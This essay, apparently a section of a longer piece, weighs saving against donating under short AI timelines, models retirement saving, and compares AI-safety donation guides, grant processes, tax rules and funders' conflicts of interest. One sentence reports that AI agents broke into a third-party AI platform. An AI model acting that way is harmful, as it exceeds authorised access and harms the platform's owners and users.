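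Shareholders might not get to keep their shares. In *Dos Capital*, his reply to Trammell and Patel, Mowshowitz called it unwise to expect today's property rights to last indefinitely once AI is far more capable than people. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who compared legal title in such a world to an ownership claim written in crayon and waved at the sea. Savings would be useless if those rights failed. But Mowshowitz also thought that if people stayed in control, a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort, which would make savings unnecessary.

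*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026) reached a similar conclusion and advised people in their thirties or younger to take the family trip to Italy now. A reader objected that money invested today might multiply a thousandfold by 2040 and eventually buy a share of the galaxy. The author replied that this needs a "Goldilocks level of power concentration", in which society is unequal enough to shut out billions of people but fair enough that the very rich never take the small investors' share. The author doubted that having $300,000 at takeoff instead of $100,000 would measurably change a family's share of what lies beyond the solar system, but still recommended an emergency fund.

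The case for a larger reserve depends on what governments would do for people without work. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warned that people with little saved could be unable to support themselves. They compared several remedies, including cash payments to everyone, state investment funds, and shares given directly to each citizen. Rich countries already make large payments to retired and disabled people, so a society can support people whose labour it doesn't need. But voters may have less power to insist on it once strikes no longer cause much disruption. Trammell and Ho added that they knew of nobody who proposes relying on the generosity of the rich. Alexander comes fairly close, since he expects private charity to supply part of the 1%. A reader of *Eleven Practical Ways* pointed out that households outside the United States have another worry, because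 their governments may have no large AI companies to tax.

### A rule for retirement saving

In *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, Denkenberger (2025) proposed a compromise in which people estimate the chance, X%, that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they plan to retire, then save X% of what they otherwise would. He made exceptions for people whose jobs AI might soon take and for those with generous employer matching. He suspected that the rule would have people save slightly too little.

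A small model shows why it might be. Suppose a woman works for one period, is retired for another of the same length, and earns no interest. Her welfare rises with the logarithm of her spending. She saves a share s of her earnings and has a probability q of an ordinary retirement. Otherwise her savings make no difference to her. She then chooses s to maximise

ln(1 − s) + q · ln(s).

At the best s, spending another dollar now must be worth as much as saving it:

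1/(1 − s) = q/s, so s = q/(1 + q).

If an ordinary retirement is certain, a worker saves half of what she earns. If the probability of an ordinary retirement, q, is 40%, she saves 0.4/1.4, or about 29%, of what she earns, which is 57% of that half.

| Chance of an ordinary retirement | Denkenberger's rule | Best saving in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% of the usual amount | 89% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% |
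| 40% | 40% | 57% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% |

The rule saves too little here because she would still have to support herself through an ordinary retirement if it comes. Suppose she earns $1 million over her career. Under the rule, she would save $200,000 and spend $800,000 while working. An extra dollar would then be worth four times as much to her in retirement as while she is working. Even with a 40% chance of needing it, saving that dollar would do her 1.6 times as much good as spending it.

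The 57% is sensitive to the assumptions, though. If she minds poverty more, so that doubling her spending cuts the value of the next dollar to a quarter instead of half, it rises to 77%. If her retirement is only half as long as her career, it falls to 50%. A state pension worth a fifth of her career earnings would lower the original figure to 36%, slightly below Denkenberger's rule, which is reasonable for a quick estimate.

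The more serious difficulty is what X should measure, because she would still need her savings if transformative AI led to an unequal future. If she assigns a 40% chance to an ordinary retirement and a 20% chance to an unequal future where she must live on what she owns, q should be 60%, and she should save 75% of the usual amount. As with a charitable fund when n is 1, investment returns don't affect the answer, even if her shares grow tenfold in the unequal future. But if she lost her wages early, she would need to save more, because the money would have to last longer.

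Age also matters a lot. Someone who shares Ord's forecast and plans to retire in five years has about an 80% chance of doing so before transformative AI, so the model's recommended saving is 89% of the usual amount. For someone who plans to retire in 2038, it is two-thirds of the usual amount. A household that already has more than its reduced target can stop saving altogether, which is roughly Kaufman and Wise's position.

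Denkenberger suggested donating much of the money this frees. He thought holidays and other treats could wait, since they will probably be easier and cheaper after AI if things go well. *Eleven Practical Ways* suggests spending it on the holiday now, because a trip adds less to a person's life once they are rich. One commenter under *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* kept saving for retirement, spent more freely on their quality of life, and gave only to work on preventing human extinction and similar disasters.

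Some people reject retirement accounts but still save. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wasn't paying into his but wanted to be financially prepared for an AI-enabled war or other disaster. *No one in my org puts money in their pension* describes a 2022 conversation with an AI safety researcher, who said that none of his colleagues took more than the minimum pension because they doubted they would need it. Several readers replied that they still paid into theirs, and one suggested that people working to prevent catastrophe could think of a pension as a performance bonus.

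Kaufman argued in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) that avoiding retirement accounts is often a mistake, at least in the United States. Savers can usually withdraw the money earlier than they think, and the accounts protect much of it in bankruptcy. He still thought so in 2026, when he decided that his own family had enough.

### What a saved or donated dollar does

A donor deciding whether to give away her savings can compare what a dollar would do in each kind of future.

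| Future | A dollar saved | A dollar donated now |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Useless afterwards, though it may help her through the months before | May have made the catastrophe slightly less likely |
| Abundance | Adds little to her comfort, but may buy scarce things such as land | May have made this future slightly more likely |
| Ordinary | Pays for retirement, illness or a lost job | Does as much good as donations do today, but leaves her with less in old age |
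| Unequal | May replace her wages, or help someone who has none, if the law still protects it | May have helped to win fairer rules, but leaves her more exposed if it didn't |

Savings mostly help their owner, whereas the main benefit of a donation to AI safety goes to everyone else. Suppose $1 billion, spent well, would reduce the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. A gift of $100,000 would then reduce it by one in a million. For a family of five, that is equivalent to saving 0.000005 lives, far too little to justify giving up a year or two of living expenses. Across 8 billion people, it is equivalent to saving 8,000 lives. The $1 billion figure is invented, but any plausible figure gives the same contrast. A family that gives away its savings makes itself less safe, so the donation makes sense only if the family cares about strangers.

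The argument can also apply to causes unrelated to AI. A biologist in their thirties with no expertise in AI safety wrote on a forum that the possibilities of AI disaster and AI-driven abundance were both reasons to give to global health now. Another user replied that AI might instead leave billions of people without work or savings, and that someone who had kept their shares could then help far more of them.

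### Which households can spare the money

The best-known advocates of saving less are mostly well off. Elon Musk, the world's richest person, said on a podcast in January 2026 that people needn't save for a retirement 10 or 20 years away because "it won't matter". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, contrasted this advice with a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had three months' expenses saved, which leaves 45% without savings to spare. Schrager (2026), replying to Musk in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, also expected AI to make Americans richer, but didn't think it could suspend the basic laws of economics. Alexander observed that people who warn of a permanent underclass are often well off too.

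Job security may be the most important difference between households. A programmer who thinks AI will transform the world within five years should also expect it to threaten programmers' jobs, perhaps well before anyone's investments gain much from it. If her household has $40,000 and spends $5,000 a month, it can last eight months without her pay, but only four if it gives away $20,000. A nurse with the same savings and AI timelines could probably afford to give more.

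Children make the reserve more important, because they bear the risk without having chosen it. Kaufman and Wise's eldest won't reach college age until after 2028, so college costs are still ahead of them. Poor health also makes the reserve more important. An ill person may have large medical bills in every future except the very best and the very worst, and in the United States losing a job often means losing health insurance.

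A household should usually pay off high-interest debt before donating. A donor who gives away $10,000 instead of paying off a $10,000 credit card balance at 20% a year is in effect borrowing at 20% to donate, and the balance, if left unpaid, more than doubles in four years. Paying off a low-interest fixed-rate mortgage is less pressing, and keeping the mortgage leaves a family with more cash in an emergency.

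Employer matching is a strong reason to keep saving. If an employer adds 50 cents to each dollar, a $10,000 contribution immediately becomes $15,000. Even a donor who planned to give all of it away later would do more good by taking the match, unless a donated dollar did over a third less good by then. Kaufman's $200,000 example shows how that could happen, but only if other donors' giving grows very quickly.

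Saving too much is also easier to correct than giving too much. A household can give its extra savings next year, though perhaps to less effect, but a charity is unlikely to return a gift when someone loses their job. A family that is unsure can give in stages, starting with money it wouldn't need even if both adults were out of work for a year. Kaufman and Wise are doing something like this by spreading their withdrawals over several years and leaving their retirement accounts untouched.

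One of their readers, whose retirement savings were far smaller, said the accounts caused "slight anxiety" and wondered whether to build a more solid pension before giving more. For most people in that position, building the pension first is probably right.

### Pledges to stop saving

Some donors limit how much more they save instead of giving away what they already have. Dan Pandori, a software engineer, pledged to donate any money he would otherwise have added to his savings. He explained that earning money to give it away is lonely, because charity workers are surrounded by people who think the work matters, while a donor in an ordinary job has to keep deciding to give among colleagues who find it odd. He wanted some pressure to keep giving.

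His pledge expires in 2030 unless he renews it, and it ends early if he goes to work for a nonprofit. It still allows him to contribute to his retirement account, partly because his employer matches half of what he puts in, and to let his savings keep up with inflation. He can also keep shares that he can't easily sell, and save in a year when that would do more good than donating.

Pandori said he spends about $45,000 a year, or 5% of his income before tax, which implies an income of around $900,000. He and his wife don't want children, and he said he would probably save more, for college, if they did. Someone on an ordinary salary could copy the expiry date and the exceptions, but would need to build a reserve before making the same promise.

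## What donation guides advise

AI safety has no standard list of top charities, so a few experienced donors and grantmakers publish their own recommendations on where to give.

### The main guides

The longest guide is *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* by Mowshowitz (2025), a blogger who evaluates applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He sorted dozens of organisations by cause and by how confident he was that each was a good choice. He also estimated how much each could use: less than $250,000, up to $2 million, or more than $2 million. He means even his lowest rating as praise, and he left out, without saying which, groups that he thought would make poor use of extra money. He tells readers to ignore him where they disagree, especially about policy.

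In July 2026 he still planned a new edition, but on 1 December he wrote in *Giving Tuesday* (2026) that he hadn't had time. He offered shorter advice instead, below a fundraising letter from Balsa Research, a policy group he leads. Anyone using the 2025 guide should check with an organisation before giving to it, because large funders expected to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025.

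Michael Dickens explains his own donations. For 2025 he started from a goal, a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe, and looked for groups working towards it. He had hoped to defer to a grantmaker but found none he trusted enough. He thinks a large minority of people in AI safety are predictably making things worse. He planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and letters to Congress.

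The *Donation guide* (2025) from AISafety.com, a directory of resources, sorts its advice by how much time the donor has. For gifts of $1 to $1,000, it advises donors with less than an hour to give to an expert-run fund or enter a donor lottery. Donors with up to 50 hours might choose a project themselves or give the money to someone whose judgement they trust. Those who make AI safety a major focus of their lives could use the money to support themselves while they work on the problem.

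The newest guide, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), covers only groups that organise the public. Most of the groups wrote their own entries and nobody independently checked the claims, so the guide is more useful as a directory than as an evaluation.

Longview gives personal advice to people who donate more than $1 million a year, and it also runs funds that accept smaller gifts. Mowshowitz found Longview's analysis useful but worried that it too strongly favoured groups whose work is easy to explain. Giving What We Can, which asks members to pledge 10% of their income, has long advised most donors to give to expert-run funds. A member of Coefficient Giving's AI policy team wrote *A case for donating to AI risk reduction* when the organisation was still called Open Philanthropy. Readers added suggestions in the comments, including a fundraising appeal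 from PauseAI US for votes in a donation election.

| Guide | Written for | How it chooses | Main advice | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | Donors of any size, including AI company staff | His own judgement, after evaluating grants | Lightcone Infrastructure first, then many others | Many groups can use money now |
| Dickens | Himself and readers who share his aims | Which groups work towards a ban | PauseAI US | Work on a ban has to start now |
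| *Donation guide* | Small donors | How many hours the donor has | A fund, a lottery or a trusted person | Money was short in mid-2025 |
| Gates | Donors and volunteers | Groups describe themselves | Grassroots advocacy | Money is needed within weeks |

None of these guides calculates whether a donor should wait. They mostly discuss where to give, assuming she has already decided to. A recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round came closer to a timing argument. He expected new donors to cover the most pressing funding gaps within a couple of years, which would make earlier gifts especially valuable. One reader sold $200,000 more of OpenAI shares than planned so that they could donate sooner.

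Expected future donations also affect what is worth funding now. In 2025, Mowshowitz gave low priority to programmes that train new researchers, because so many existing groups needed money. He granted that such programmes would look better if AI company staff were about to start donating, since there would then be jobs for the people they trained.

### Funds, regranters and lotteries

A donor who gives directly to an organisation decides where her money goes, but she has to judge the organisation herself. An expert-run fund pools many people's gifts and lets a few grantmakers choose which projects to support. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which AISafety.com suggests, usually makes grants in the low six figures. Mowshowitz had high confidence in it, partly because other evaluators thought its leader, Thomas Larsen, was good at judging projects.

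He had much less confidence in the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, mostly to individuals. He didn't know whether its process was accurate or favoured insiders, and suspected that the fund's managers didn't know either. He also asked whether its marginal grants, the ones a new donor's gift would pay for, were much worse than its average ones.

Donors on Manifund can give money to a regranter, who decides which projects to fund with it. Manifund compares its regranters to angel investors, who back companies before larger investors will. It has offered donors who give more than $50,000 a year the chance to sponsor a new regranter. Mowshowitz, who is a regranter himself, refused to fund regranting organisations when he was allocating the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, because he could fund good projects directly. But he thinks they are a reasonable choice for a small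 donor who would otherwise do little research.

A donor lottery is another solution to the same problem. Suppose ten people each put in $10,000 and one of them, drawn at random, decides where the whole $100,000 goes. Each person directs $10,000 on average, the same as without the lottery, but only the winner has to do any research. Spending 50 hours on research makes far more sense for $100,000 than for $10,000. However, the other nine have no say in where their money goes, so a lottery suits people who trust one another's aims.

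### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, each recommender estimates how much good each additional amount of money would do at each organisation. The recommenders then take turns giving to whichever organisation they think would make the best use of the next dollar.

Suppose two recommenders, Ruth and Omar, each control $200,000 and give it away in steps of $100,000. The table shows how highly each of them scores the first, second and third $100,000 given to each of three invented projects.

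| Project | Ruth's scores | Omar's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Research group | 10, 7, 3 | 4, 2, 1 |
| Protest group | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 5, 2 |
| Video channel | 6, 2, 0 | 7, 3, 1 |

Ruth goes first and funds the research group, which she scores at 10. Omar funds the protest group. Ruth then gives the research group another $100,000, because she scores a second grant there at 7 and the video channel at 6. Omar funds the video channel, which he prefers to more protests. The research group ends up with $200,000 and the other two with $100,000 each. If Ruth had controlled all $400,000, she would have given the protest group nothing.

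The real process uses software and much smaller steps. Funders rank the recommenders in the same way, so the recommenders they trust more direct more of the money.

One enthusiastic recommender can get a project funded even if the others see no value in it. This helps explain the variety of Jaan Tallinn's giving, which has included longevity research and advocacy for the legal rights of rivers. A recommender can also get a project funded that others consider harmful.

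Recommenders can also game the process by scoring a popular project low and leaving others to pay for it. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Mowshowitz accepted that this could happen but thought the other participants would notice.

He was more worried about time. The fund's 2026 round had more than 200 applications even after a first filter, and recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours on it, or about nine minutes per application if they divided the time equally. He spent much longer and still felt rushed.

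Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, offers a version of the S-process to more donors. Oliver Habryka, who runs it, explained in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) how participants share costs. Suppose one funder with a $3 million budget would give a project up to $100,000, and another with a $1 million budget would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller pays $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

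The platform is meant for funders who will probably give at least $50,000 in a round, so someone with $100,000 could take part. It charges 5% on top of her grants, of which 2% goes to the evaluators whose advice she follows. Habryka suggests spending about ten hours getting to know the evaluators, or about 50 if she wants to pick organisations herself. She can see the applications and nearly all the evaluations before committing any money, which is much more than donors to most funds can see.

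### Research or advocacy

Dickens thinks donors neglect policy and advocacy much more than technical research. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, an academic chapter, also finds that philanthropy in this field focuses unusually heavily on technical rather than social problems.

He supports a ban because he believes nobody knows how to write safety rules that would prevent extinction. In his view, the best available result is not to build superintelligent AI yet. He expects the campaign to fail, but he expects every other plan to fail too and thinks this one is the least bad. Someone more hopeful about technical research or ordinary regulation has much less reason to copy his choices.

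He chose PauseAI US because it was small, no grantmaker supported it, and he knew of nobody else running letter-writing campaigns on AI safety bills. He had also reviewed studies of protest movements and concluded that large peaceful protests probably help, but he found no good evidence about small ones.

A commenter on his earlier guide, *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), thought that donations to PauseAI US did more harm than good. The commenter had seen PauseAI's global organisation make an exaggerated claim about cybersecurity, which it corrected when challenged, and feared that such claims would make experts dismiss everything else the movement said. They considered PauseAI US even worse at avoiding mistakes that backfire. The risk of backfiring matters more for advocacy than for most research, because a weak paper usually goes unread.

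The two most detailed guides, by Dickens and Mowshowitz, both recommend Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international agreement to halt AI progress. Dickens counts it in MIRI's favor that he has liked it for ten years, because this makes him expect to keep liking it. Mowshowitz doesn't fully agree with MIRI's approach, and says people should fund it only if they share its view of the danger.

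He also strongly recommends METR, which tests what the most advanced models can do. He calls it the gold standard for outside evaluations and a good place for very large gifts. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* objects that tests can warn people about dangerous systems but can't make them safe. That is true, but Palisade's work is based on the idea that warnings can persuade governments to act. How much a donor should value testing depends on whether she expects anyone to respond to the warnings.

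Mowshowitz and Dickens disagree most sharply about which allies to fund. Mowshowitz rates the Foundation for American Innovation highly, although one of its researchers, Dean Ball, was perhaps the most important opponent of a California AI safety bill that Mowshowitz supported. He values the group because it can talk to Republicans in their own terms, which few others in the field can do. Dickens won't fund groups that seem half-hearted about extinction risk. This rule keeps him from funding work that drifts away from his aims, but passing a law requires votes from people who don't share those aims.

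### Safe choices and overlooked ones

Other funders have rejected many of the groups still looking for money. Suppose 100 projects apply for grants and 40 are good. A large funder supports 50 of them, including 35 of the good ones. Only five of the remaining 50 are good, so a small donor who picks one of the 50 at random has a one-in-ten chance of picking a good one.

Mowshowitz therefore advises donors to use what they know that others don't. He especially likes unconditional grants to people who have already done good work, so that they can stop writing grant applications. He lives on this kind of support himself.

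*My grantmaking strategy* describes a similar approach. Its author prefers people he has seen doing useful things to people with polished applications, and mostly makes grants below $50,000. But he also tells applicants which phrases he will search for on Lightcone Commons and promises to read any application that uses them, which will presumably lead ambitious applicants to include them all.

Large funders also avoid some work for reasons of their own. The 2024 recommender estimated that Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main foundation, supplied over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety but had stopped funding several kinds of work. Groups doing that work could reach only about a quarter of the available money, and they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other groups to win a grant in his round. If he was right, the best groups he rejected were much better than those Good Ventures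 was narrowly rejecting.

That gap has probably narrowed. Besides joining the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Dustin Moskovitz, whose money Good Ventures gives away, was due to take part in the first round of Lightcone Commons. But a billionaire can't fill every remaining gap alone. Dickens spoke to someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, who thought its best opportunities depended on small donors because the law caps how much each person can give to its political committee.

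Mowshowitz warns against taking this search for gaps too far. If donors pay only for what would otherwise go unfunded, a group that funds its best project first looks worse than one that leaves its best project unfunded and appeals for help. He would rather reward good groups before they are in trouble.

His own first choice is Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley. He thinks losing either would be a serious mistake, and that the organisation could use more than ten times its running costs of about $3 million a year. On Manifund in 2024, Dickens praised the group's account of its work and gave it $100 as a vote of confidence, but he wasn't convinced it was the best use of his money. A reader of *Introducing Lightcone Commons* asked why donors should trust Lightcone to coordinate other people's giving when it so often seems close to bankruptcy itself.

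### Why nobody can give a cost per life saved

GiveWell can estimate what it costs to save a life with malaria nets because researchers have compared places that received nets with similar places that didn't. Nobody can make that kind of comparison for human extinction, which can happen only once. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* points out that the harm may lie entirely in the future, where funders can't study it to learn which strategies worked.

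Donors can look at intermediate results, such as laws passed, papers published or people placed in government, but these can mislead badly. One forum commenter recalled a group proudly reporting that someone it had placed had written the AI safety memo sent to the National Security Council. The administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite about a week before the group's report.

A full estimate has to connect several such steps. For a lobbying group, a donor might guess how much her gift changes the chance of a law, how much the law changes what companies do, and how much that changes the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the 90% range for each guess extends a factor of ten in either direction, and the errors are independent. The 90% range for the combined estimate could then extend a factor of about 54 in either direction. The top of that range is nearly 3,000 times the bottom, so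 two careful people could rank the same charities in opposite orders.

The estimates are much easier to make when the goal's value can be measured in money. Balsa campaigns against the Jones Act, which restricts shipping between American ports to American ships. Its fundraising letter in *Giving Tuesday* quotes Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving, whose global health and wellbeing teams want each dollar to produce 1,000 dollars' worth of benefit in their own units. He calculated that, by this standard, a 1% chance of repealing the act ten years early would be worth $1.7 million. This implies that early repeal is worth about 170 billion of those units. Economists can use shipping data to debate that figure, but nobody has data for the 1% chance. An AI safety donor has to guess both the value of success and the probability of achieving it.

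*The GiveWiki's top picks in AI safety for the giving season* instead used records of past donations to rank projects by how widely the donors with the best track records trusted them. Its top three were FAR AI, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the Alignment Research Center. Mowshowitz later had high confidence in the Alignment Research Center, medium in FAR AI and low in the Simon Institute, which works on international cooperation. He said it was hard to tell useful diplomacy from talk.

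GiveWiki's ranking is easy to use, but it can't show that the trusted donors were right. Much of its data came from large funders, so it may also lead people to groups that already had money. Dickens tried to estimate the value of letter-writing campaigns directly and found that they looked good, but he had to guess how much a letter changes a politician's mind. A donor can easily calculate the cost per view of an educational video, but a view could make the world safer only through several further steps.

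The guides therefore rely heavily on judgement and sometimes on confidential information. Mowshowitz says that the Effective Institutions Project, which advises on AI policy, helped to improve safety practices at a major AI company, but that he has to keep the details confidential. He also cites private information about the Center for AI Safety and the Foundation for American Innovation. He may well be right about all three, but readers can't check, so they can't be more confident in these groups than they are in him.

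### Tax rules and donor-advised funds

Dickens divided his 2025 guide in two because most of his charitable money is in a DAF, which he can't use to support political groups. His tentative favourite among those groups was ControlAI, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns against developing superintelligence, and he would have to give to it from his other money. The donor mentioned earlier who regretted using a DAF had run into the same limit. This limit may never matter to someone who already knows she wants to fund research. But a donor who is still deciding gives up a lot for the tax deduction, because money in a DAF can never go to lobbying groups or candidates.

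A 501(c)(4) can lobby freely and take part in elections, as long as elections aren't its main activity, but a 501(c)(3) can't support or oppose candidates. Some organisations have one of each. The Center for AI Safety, for example, does research through a 501(c)(3) and political work through its Action Fund. Mowshowitz advises donors who wouldn't get a tax benefit anyway to give to the Action Fund first.

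US rules on deducting charitable gifts changed in 2026. People who itemise (list their deductions instead of taking the standard amount) can now deduct only the part of their gifts above 0.5% of their adjusted gross income. For those in the top tax bracket, each deducted dollar saves at most 35 cents in tax, down from 37. People who don't itemise can deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts, or $2,000 for a married couple, but not gifts to a donor-advised fund (DAF).

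Under these rules, donors can save tax by giving several years' donations at once. Suppose a couple with an income of $200,000 and no other itemized deductions gives $20,000 a year. That is less than their standard deduction of $32,200, so they take the standard deduction plus $2,000 a year for charity, which adds $6,000 over three years. If they instead give all $60,000 in the first year, they can deduct $59,000, which is $26,800 more than the standard deduction. At a 22% tax rate, giving early saves them about $4,600. They could also put the $60,000 in a DAF and choose the charities later, subject to the DAF's restrictions.

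Donors outside the United States face different rules. In Britain, the Gift Aid scheme lets a charity claim 25p from the government for each pound a taxpayer gives. German donors usually need to give to a German organisation to get a tax deduction, and the donation platform Effektiv Spenden has set up an AI safety fund they can use. Most foreigners can't legally give to American candidates or their committees. Donors abroad should therefore check which of a guide's recommendations they can support before comparing them.

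### Donors and authors with something to gain

As AI company staff begin to donate, more of the groups that monitor those companies will depend on these donations. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism has already grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI.

The ties can be indirect. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Redwood Research was one of the groups that investigated. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The couple behind Coefficient Giving were early investors in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Nothing suggests that this influenced the investigation, but OpenAI could reasonably have asked about it.

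Like a donor who owns lab shares, a group can have a financial interest in the industry's success even if nobody pressures it. Suppose a group gets $3 million of its $5 million annual budget from Anthropic's staff. If it helps pass a law that halves Anthropic's share price, and the staff halve their giving in response, the group loses $1.5 million a year. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent cited an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Another thought a crash might not matter much, because AI safety money would be less useful if AI had stalled.

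Refusing all money from AI company staff would be a significant loss. Mowshowitz thinks these donors are especially well placed to judge technical research because they understand the work and know the people. He would even like the companies to pay METR's whole budget, though a critic like Williams would presumably see such company funding as the problem.

Tallinn lets other people decide where his money goes. According to Mowshowitz, Tallinn set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund largely so that he could truthfully tell people who wanted money that the choice wasn't his. This also gives the groups less reason to please him. An AI company employee could do something similar by giving through a fund whose managers don't work in the industry. The 2024 recommender suggested that groups find more funders, since many got about 80% of their money from one source. That would help less if all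 the new funders owned shares in the same companies. A group that investigates AI companies could also publish how much it receives from their staff and limit the fraction of its funding that comes from them.

The people who write these guides have their own interests. Mowshowitz lists Balsa first in his guide and his own blog second, and tells readers he is putting himself at the top. He sits on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, which used to be Lightcone's parent organisation. He is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, where directing $2 million of grants would earn him $40,000. He discloses all these roles, and anyone who knows the field well enough to write such a guide will probably have similar ties. But his ties to Lightcone give donors a particular reason to seek a second opinion on it.

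Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains AISafety.com, also asks for donations, though its advice for small donors doesn't include giving to the organization itself. Gates recommends funding grassroots groups and had earlier founded one. Dickens seems to have the fewest ties, but PauseAI US was already his main choice the year before, and like most donors, he probably doesn't want to find that he was wrong.
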